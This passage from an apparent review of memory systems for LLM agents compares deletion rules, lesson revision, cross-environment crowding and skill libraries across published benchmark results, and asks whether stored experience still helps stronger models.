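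The average does not show whether the record caused the failures. The health-records agent reads four records from memory at a time, so failures that occur when it reads a good record may come from a bad one read with it or from a run of hard questions.

The next table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right. "Answer" means the system used known answers to decide what to add and delete, and "judge" means it used a language model. The baselines differ from those above by a few hundredths of a point because the paper prints them slightly differently.

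| Deletion rule | Health, answer | Health, judge | Driving, answer | Driving, judge | Intrusion, answer | Intrusion, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.89 | 31.35 | 50.94 | 37.04 | 63.33 | 60.67 |
| Rarely retrieved | 39.04 | 30.30 | 50.94 | 36.39 | 61.83 | 59.58 |
| Poor history | 42.65 | 32.04 | 51.81 | 34.02 | 67.67 | 53.08 |
| Both rules | 42.88 | 29.52 | 49.81 | 35.63 | 63.50 | 53.83 |

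Deleting rarely retrieved records made little difference to accuracy but shrank the memories a great deal. The health-records memory fell from 1,012 records to 302 with the known-answer check, and to 248 with both rules. (The paper's formula for the combined rule deletes only records that fail both tests, but that could not produce a smaller memory than either rule alone, so the experiment probably deleted records that failed either one.)

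Deleting records with a poor history helped all three agents when the system had the right answers. When it relied on the model judge instead, deletion lowered the intrusion agent's accuracy by more than seven points. An unreliable judge can do harm both by letting in bad records and by deleting good ones.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains from this rule to the removal of records that cause "misaligned experience replay". These records resemble the current task, but the agent's output is quite different from the output they contain. In the health-records test, the deleted records matched the tasks they were retrieved for about as well as the retained ones did, but the agent's code resembled the code in them much less. Such a record may be correct but unsuited to the new task, like the true but misleading memories in ALFWorld.

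The researchers also tested what happens when the kind of task changes over time. They sorted the health-records and driving tasks into three groups of similar tasks and gave the agents one group after another. Performance stayed fairly close to that of an agent given the tasks in mixed order. For health records, using both deletion rules worked better than the history rule alone, perhaps because the combination removed records from the previous group sooner. This change in tasks was milder than the change in the MATE experiment because the correct answer to an old question stayed correct.

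### Successes that teach the wrong thing

JARVIS-1 stores only successful plans. Filtering by success can still let errors into memory, because a successful run can include steps that did nothing, and a system that stores the whole run stores those steps too.

*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a robot that had to put a pen in a holder. In four of its seven successful practice runs, the success signal came while the robot was adjusting a pen that already seemed to be in place. The robot's memory contained both a recommendation to make this adjustment and a note that it might not have caused the success. The robot then succeeded in only 5 of 20 test runs. In another task, tightening a nut, it moved mostly to positions stored in its memory in all 20 runs, 14 of which succeeded. The stored recipe worked often enough to look sound, but the robot followed it just as closely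 in the 6 runs that failed.

The success signal can also be wrong. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 7,937 web-browsing runs that WebArena's automatic scorer had accepted as correct. A language model that could see the reference answers flagged 412 of the runs, or 5 percent, as lucky. In 345 of these, the agent had given no answer. The scorer counted an empty answer as correct on tasks where the right response was that no matching item exists. The language model flagged 14 percent of the accepted runs on the map website. Two people reviewed a sample and confirmed 86 of the 94 flags on which they reached a clear verdict.

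One of these cases shows how a success can lead to false claims. The task was to find the user's software projects with more than 100 stars, and the reference answer was that there were none. An early version of Hippo drew the lesson that it should answer "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. The agent retrieved this lesson for three related tasks and answered "N/A" each time, although matching projects existed. It failed all eight attempts at each task. If the agent gave that answer without checking the star counts, it invented a fact about the website, which is a hallucination even under the narrower definition.

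A later version of Hippo produced a lesson to sort the projects by stars and check the counts. With this lesson, the agent succeeded in all 24 attempts at the same three tasks. By then, the researchers had excluded lucky successes and stopped showing the reference answer to the model that writes the lessons. Either change could explain the improvement.

Filtering out failures can also discard useful experience, since ExpRAG-LoRA showed that an agent can benefit from failed attempts. But ExpRAG labels failed attempts as failures, whereas the store-everything rule presents them as examples to follow.

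### Lessons that survive deletion

Deleting a bad lesson does not undo what the agent did while following it. If a lesson says to search every drawer before looking at the countertops, the agent's next runs will include long drawer searches. A model that later summarizes those runs may write the same lesson again, even if the system has deleted the original. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

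As a remedy, they store runs and outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, their agent either reads retrieved runs directly or has a model write new advice from them, which the system discards afterward. The table compares this approach with a version that keeps the advice for later tasks, giving success rates in percent on tasks the agents had not practiced.

| Model and environment | Advice discarded | Advice kept |
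|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Llama 4 Scout completed 29.3 percent of ALFWorld tasks with no memory, so keeping lessons alongside past runs eliminated the memory's entire benefit. Across nine combinations of model and environment, agents completed an average of 53.5 percent of tasks with a memory of runs alone and 49.3 percent with a memory of both runs and lessons. In ExpeL's original ALFWorld experiment, however, using both gave the best results.

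These results show that stored lessons can hurt, but not that bad lessons lead to more bad lessons. Wang and colleagues looked at whether lessons derived from runs that retrieved a "bad" lesson tended to be bad too, and found that they did in most of the six settings. But they counted a lesson as bad if agents that retrieved it succeeded less often, which could also happen if the lesson was retrieved on harder tasks. The researchers say this analysis cannot establish a cause.

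They also gave an agent deliberately correct or incorrect lessons for 30 AppWorld tasks. It completed 40 percent with correct lessons, 23 percent with none and 20 percent with incorrect ones. The incorrect lessons did little immediate harm compared with having none, so any large loss would have to build up over time. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports such a build-up when agents add one lesson after another, especially if each lesson only has to help with the task it came from.

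Hippo, a system from Song and colleagues, keeps lessons but revises them. It compares eight attempts at the same task, writes a lesson that specifies when it applies, and checks that lesson against similar ones already in memory. It can then replace an old lesson. With GPT-5.6 Sol on WebArena, this raised success from 64.2 percent without memory to 72.9 percent. Adding lessons without changing or deleting old ones gave 70.1 percent. Letting the model freely rewrite and merge old lessons gave 54.6 percent, well below the result without memory, so revision can introduce errors as well as remove them.

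The difference between adding and replacing lessons grew over a longer series of software-repair tasks. After 400 tasks, Hippo solved 86 percent of the first 50 tasks when it returned to them and 82 percent of 50 new ones. The version that only added lessons solved 72 and 66 percent. Two earlier memory systems, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, helped at first but later did worse than an agent with no memory. By then they held 270 and 665 entries, compared with Hippo's 83. Song and colleagues suggest that wrong lessons kept misleading the agent or that new entries crowded out useful old ones, but they did not separate the two causes.

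### When new experience crowds out old

Crowding can lower performance even if every record is correct. An agent that handles kitchen tasks well may do worse after its memory fills up with shopping and database runs. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LifeMem*, measured this by filling agents' memories with runs from ten environments, one after another, beginning with ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Their measure, backward transfer, is the average relative change in performance on earlier tasks:

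$$\text{BwT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\frac{s^i_{\text{end}} - s^i_{\text{then}}}{s^i_{\text{then}}}$$

Here $s^i_{\text{then}}$ is the score on task set $i$ just after the memory received that set's runs, $s^i_{\text{end}}$ is the score on the same set after the memory received all the runs, and $N$ is the number of task sets. A negative value means later experience made the agent worse at earlier tasks.

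Synapse, a system that retrieves whole runs, completed 48.51 percent of ALFWorld tasks with GPT-4o-mini after storing the ALFWorld runs. Its score rose to 50.75 percent after the ScienceWorld runs, fell to 40.30 percent after runs of tool use and web search, and ended at 44.78 percent. The overall drop was 3.73 points, or 7.7 percent of the original score, which amounts to five fewer tasks completed out of 134.

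LifeMem, the researchers' own system, groups runs by the procedure they follow and writes a short set of general rules for each group. For a new task, it retrieves similar runs from the same environment and the rules for their groups. The table compares it with Synapse, ExpeL and AutoSkill, which extracts written skills from successful runs. Final scores are averages over nine test sets. ReAct, which has no memory, scored 28.84, 41.14 and 33.98 with the three models.

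| Model | Measure | Synapse | ExpeL | AutoSkill | LifeMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Final score | 39.18 | 41.85 | 33.22 | 44.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Backward transfer (%) | -7.04 | +3.10 | -8.54 | +5.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-exp | Final score | 46.38 | 43.85 | 40.62 | 48.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-exp | Backward transfer (%) | -0.60 | -0.28 | -9.09 | +3.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | Final score | 41.96 | 43.29 | 35.79 | 46.52 |
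| Qwen3-32B | Backward transfer (%) | -2.24 | -1.17 | -6.17 | +6.68 |

LifeMem was the only system whose scores on earlier tasks improved on average with all three models, but its ALFWorld score with DeepSeek fell by 6 percent. With GPT-4o-mini, AutoSkill's ALFWorld score fell by two-thirds to 6.72 percent, below the 10.45 percent that ReAct achieved without memory. Several test sets have 100 tasks or fewer, so many of the smaller changes amount to only one or two tasks.

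*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that ordinary memory updates caused a milder loss, with an average gap of 2.3 percent on old tasks. Protecting memories that had proved reliable reduced the gap to 0.7 percent.

Crowding could also cause hallucinations, although Qiu and colleagues did not count any. In one failure on a fact-checking task, Synapse retrieved runs from a benchmark with different commands, which misled the agent about what it could do. An agent that copies such a command is calling an action its environment does not have. LifeMem avoids this by retrieving runs only from the same environment, which may account for much of its advantage. With those runs but no written rules, GPT-4o-mini still scored 42.84, compared with 44.13 for the full system.

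The order in which experience arrives also affects performance. When Qiu and colleagues mixed the tasks at random instead of grouping them by environment, LifeMem's score with GPT-4o-mini fell to 39.63, barely above ExpeL's 39.37 and Synapse's 39.18. Holding new runs in small batches of the same kind before adding them to memory raised the score to 41.64.

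## Whether memory still helps stronger models

Many of the largest gains from memory so far went to models that had the most room to improve, such as Ministral 3-8B with ExpRAG. Without memory, a stronger model can already work out the command format from a list and plan to pick up a mug before washing it. Memory then mostly adds knowledge of a particular environment, such as how many results an app returns per page. Studies that test whether memory helps stronger models measure task success, so they seldom show which errors it corrects.

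### XferAgent

In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a memory that several agents share. Their main test was GAIA, a set of questions that an assistant has to answer by searching the web, reading documents and running code. The agents practiced on 165 questions, and the researchers then froze the memory and tested it on 301 others. They also ran tests on 274 ALFWorld tasks and 60 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

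| Memory | GAIA, GPT-5.6 Luna | GAIA, Qwen3-Next-80B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | MBPP, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.17 | 27.57 | 84.7 | 50.0 |
| AgentKB | 46.51 | 28.90 | 88.3 | 50.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 46.18 | 26.91 | 85.0 | 46.7 |
| ExpGraph | 47.51 | 27.24 | 88.3 | 48.3 |
| Mem0 | 44.85 | 25.91 | 84.7 | 45.0 |
| LightMem | 41.86 | 21.59 | 81.8 | 40.0 |
| XferAgent | 52.16 | 29.57 | 88.7 | 53.3 |

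With GPT-5.6 Luna, the stronger of the two GAIA models, all five competing methods scored below the agent without memory.

XferAgent stores short texts instead of whole runs. It turns successes into strategies and failures into warnings about what to avoid or check. Each agent keeps its own texts, and a shared store holds versions without the original question or answer. Links connect texts with similar content. For a new task, XferAgent finds the most similar texts, follows their links to related ones, and ranks the candidates by their similarity to the task and their past results. If no candidate scores high enough, it adds nothing to the prompt.

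When a text is in both stores, its past results give it this score:

$$s = \frac{z + \kappa\, s_{\text{others}}}{n + \kappa}$$

Here $n$ is the number of earlier tasks for which this agent had the text in its prompt, $z$ is the agent's total score on those tasks, $s_{\text{others}}$ is the text's score from other agents, and $\kappa$ sets how much their results count. Suppose $\kappa$ is 2 and a text's score from other agents is 0.8. If this agent has used the text three times and succeeded once, the score drops to (1 + 1.6) / 5, or 0.52. XferAgent also adds a small bonus for texts that agents have rarely used.

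This record of results seems to matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues ranked texts without it, Luna scored 48.17 percent on GAIA, exactly the same as with no memory. With only the agent's own texts, Luna scored 46.84 percent, and with only the shared ones, 50.83 percent. (The paper concludes from these figures that the agent's own experience contributed more, but they point the other way.)

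XferAgent's 12-question lead on GAIA may be partly luck. In a separate 45-question test, accuracy ranged from 46.67 to 57.78 percent when the researchers changed two settings, even though the changes did not affect which texts the agent retrieved. With that much random variation, two identical agents would often differ by two points or more on 301 questions. Most of the other methods' losses are also too small to show harm, so it is safer to conclude only that these methods failed to help Luna. LightMem's 6-point loss is the most likely to reflect real harm.

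The other results show even smaller gaps. XferAgent completed 11 more ALFWorld tasks than the agent without memory, but only one more than AgentKB or ExpGraph. On MBPP, it solved two more problems than the agent without memory.

Li and colleagues also let the agent work through the 165 practice questions three times, updating its memory as it went. The share of questions it had solved at least once rose from 56.36 to 74.55 percent. The no-memory agent solved 52.12 percent, but it tried each question only once, whereas RAP's main test gave both agents three attempts.

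### Simple retrieval against elaborate memories

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) compared memory systems on Gemini and Claude models. The agent works through a series of tasks, learns after each one whether it succeeded, and updates its memory. The simplest method, ExpRAG, retrieves the four most similar past tasks. It is a different system from the ExpRAG that Ferraz and colleagues tested. The researchers' more elaborate system, ReMem, also lets the agent reason about the retrieved runs and discard unhelpful ones before it acts.

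The table gives average success rates, in percent, over ALFWorld, BabyAI, ScienceWorld and a set of symbolic planning problems.

| Model | ReAct | Six other memory systems | Simple retrieval | ReMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27 | 22–25 | 51 | 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57 | 47–50 | 63 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | 29–31 | 46 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 33–37 | 43 | 50 |

Simple retrieval did better than all six other systems with every model. It added 24 points to ReAct's score for Haiku, the weaker Claude model, but only 6 for Sonnet. With ReMem, however, Sonnet gained 21 points, nearly as much as Haiku did. A stronger model may be better at judging which memories to discard. ReMem also gives the agent extra rounds of reasoning, which could help a strong model even without memory.

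The pattern is different on ToolBench, which tests whether a model can find and set up the right software function. Four models scored between 71 and 81 percent without memory, and all four scored 87 or 88 percent with simple retrieval. One would expect this if the memory supplied facts about the functions that none of the models had. But the memory came from earlier questions in the same test, so it may have contained the function that a later question required.

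### Six models on the same apps

Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, compared a wider range of models on 168 AppWorld tasks. Each model wrote short lessons from its own practice runs and merged the duplicates, and the merged lessons were then added to its prompt. The last column of this table shows the gain from memory as a share of the tasks that the model failed without it.

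| Model | No memory (%) | All lessons (%) | Failures removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 38 |
| GLM-5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 89.3 | 47 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4 | 64.6 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 | 51.2 | 19 |

The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, gained the most in points, but GPT-5.5 gained twice as much as gpt-oss-120b when the gain is measured as a share of failures. Neither measure rises or falls steadily with model strength. GPT-5.5's gain is only about five tasks, which Jayaram and colleagues regard as the limit of noise.

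The models differed in how much memory they could use. DeepSeek did best with all 191 of its lessons, including 144 that each came from a single practice run. When a model condensed the lessons into 12 general rules, DeepSeek's gain fell from 9.5 to 2.9 points. Apparently, DeepSeek already had most of the general knowledge and benefited from the details. The weaker gpt-oss-120b scored 55.4 percent with about 29 selected lessons, better than with its full set of 199.

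Such details can be specific to one app. For example, one lesson was to keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app's default was 5, so it mistook the first page for the last. This was a hallucination only if the agent had already read the app's default; otherwise it was a bad guess. A model can be good at programming and still not know a particular app's default page size. The researchers fixed the lesson by hand, telling the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page came back empty.

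Memory can also make a strong model perform worse. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a short summary of a related repair, then details if it got stuck. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of bugs fixed rose from 24.9 to 27.6 percent over three runs, a gain that was not statistically significant, while costs fell by 17 percent. The strongest models did worse with the same memory, although the researchers ran each of them only once. They suggest that an agent that has already found the bug gains little from an old solution, which may lead it away from its own.

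### Skills that people write

Dong and colleagues looked for cases where skills (written instructions) did harm. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much skills help on average. They collected 87 tasks from fields such as hydrology, finance and cybersecurity, with human-written skills for each, and ran 18 combinations of model and agent software with and without the skills.

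The skills raised average success from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and every combination improved. With the same agent software, GPT-5.5 had the highest baseline, 51.5 percent, and gained 15.8 points, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest, 16 percent, and gained 4.1. In one task, agents had to identify places at risk of flooding from records of river flow. Without skills, they improvised their statistical methods and succeeded 1.9 percent of the time. A skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and the functions to call raised this to 68.5 percent. The average gain was 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering, where models have seen far more training material.

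These figures come from favorable conditions. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) object in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that the skills are also too closely tailored to the tasks. For a similar flooding task, the skills supplied the data source, the web address for the flood thresholds and the code to count flooding days.

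Liu and colleagues therefore made agents search for skills in a collection of about 34,000. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 35.4 percent of tasks without skills and 51.2 percent when it received the tailored skills. It completed 40.1 percent when it had to find the tailored skills in the collection, and 38.4 percent when the researchers removed them from the collection. With the tailored skills removed, two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, did slightly worse than with no skills at all. Opus opened a skill in only 16 percent of its runs in that condition, so it may have avoided harm by ignoring most of what it found.

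### Skills that models write for themselves

For three of the SkillsBench combinations, a model read the task and wrote its own skills, and then a fresh session tried to solve the task. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | No skills | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

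Self-written skills lowered success by 8 to 12 points. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports an average loss of 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark.

One explanation for the loss with self-written skills is that a model cannot write down what it does not know. In one case, a self-written skill stated that a 3D scan was in millimeters, while the human-written one warned against assuming this. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept both answers. But part of the loss probably comes from the setup. In most of the GPT-5.5 and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the self-written skills, and an unopened file is unlikely to lower the agent's score by 11 points. With Claude, writing the skills sometimes used up the run before the agent had produced an answer.

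This was also not a test of experience memory, because the model wrote its instructions without having attempted the task or seen any graded runs. The AppWorld models, by contrast, learned from practice and mostly improved.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

An agent with memory often has other advantages over one without it, such as more attempts or more tokens, which could raise its score even without past experience. Pu and colleagues tested this by letting an agent without memory make several attempts at each task. That agent used 8.2 to 10 million tokens, compared with 2.9 to 4.8 million for their memory system, and still scored lower on average. Token counts should also include the tokens used to write the memory, which most papers omit. *MemDelta* (2026) reports that writing can take more than 80 percent of an agent's total running time.

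A fair comparison also requires the rest of the prompt to match. Jayaram and colleagues' agent scored 9 points higher with their lessons than an agent using ACE, another memory system. But the ACE agent had a different prompt with more worked examples, and it scored 8 points lower even without memory. Measured against each agent's own baseline, the lessons added 9.5 points and ACE added 8.4. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) also tests an agent with the memory software but only a neutral starting memory. This agent did no better than the plain agent on four models, so any later gain must come from the memory's learned contents.

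Success signals also matter, because they let an agent store only its successes, as in Evo-Memory's main tests. When Wei and colleagues stored failures too, the average for simple retrieval across ALFWorld and ScienceWorld fell from 56 to 38 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 60 to 52 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Finally, the memory should come from tasks outside the test.

| Study | Equal attempts | No extra tokens | Fixed example in baseline | No success signals during test | Memory separate from test |
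|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, XferAgent on GAIA | Yes | No | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues, Evo-Memory | Yes | No | Not stated | No | No |
| Jayaram and colleagues, AppWorld | Yes | No, but reported | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, REM | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, human-written skills | Yes | No | No | Yes | Disputed |

### Weak models or missing facts?

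These results may mean that memory mainly makes up for a weak model, so it should help less as models improve. Simple retrieval helped Haiku far more than Sonnet, REM's memory made the strongest coding models perform worse, and raw runs lowered gpt-5.4-mini's score in the MATE experiment.

The other reading is that memory supplies local facts that no model can have in advance. This explains why GPT-5.5 gained so much from human-written skills, and why DeepSeek lost most of its gain when its lessons became general rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved with RPMS's hand-written rules and memories.

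For strong models, the second interpretation fits the evidence better when the agent cannot easily find the facts itself. A coding agent can read the relevant files, so a summary of an old repair may add little. But an agent estimating flood risk cannot find the standard method in the river data, so a memory of that method may help.

ALFWorld is a poor test of whether memory still helps stronger models. It has few rules, and facts such as where the mug is change with every kitchen. With RPMS, Sonnet 4.5 failed only two of the test tasks, which leaves almost no room for a better memory to improve the result. *EvoMemBench* (2026) selects tasks partly for whether they leave such room. GAIA still has room for improvement, since Luna failed nearly half of its questions even with XferAgent.
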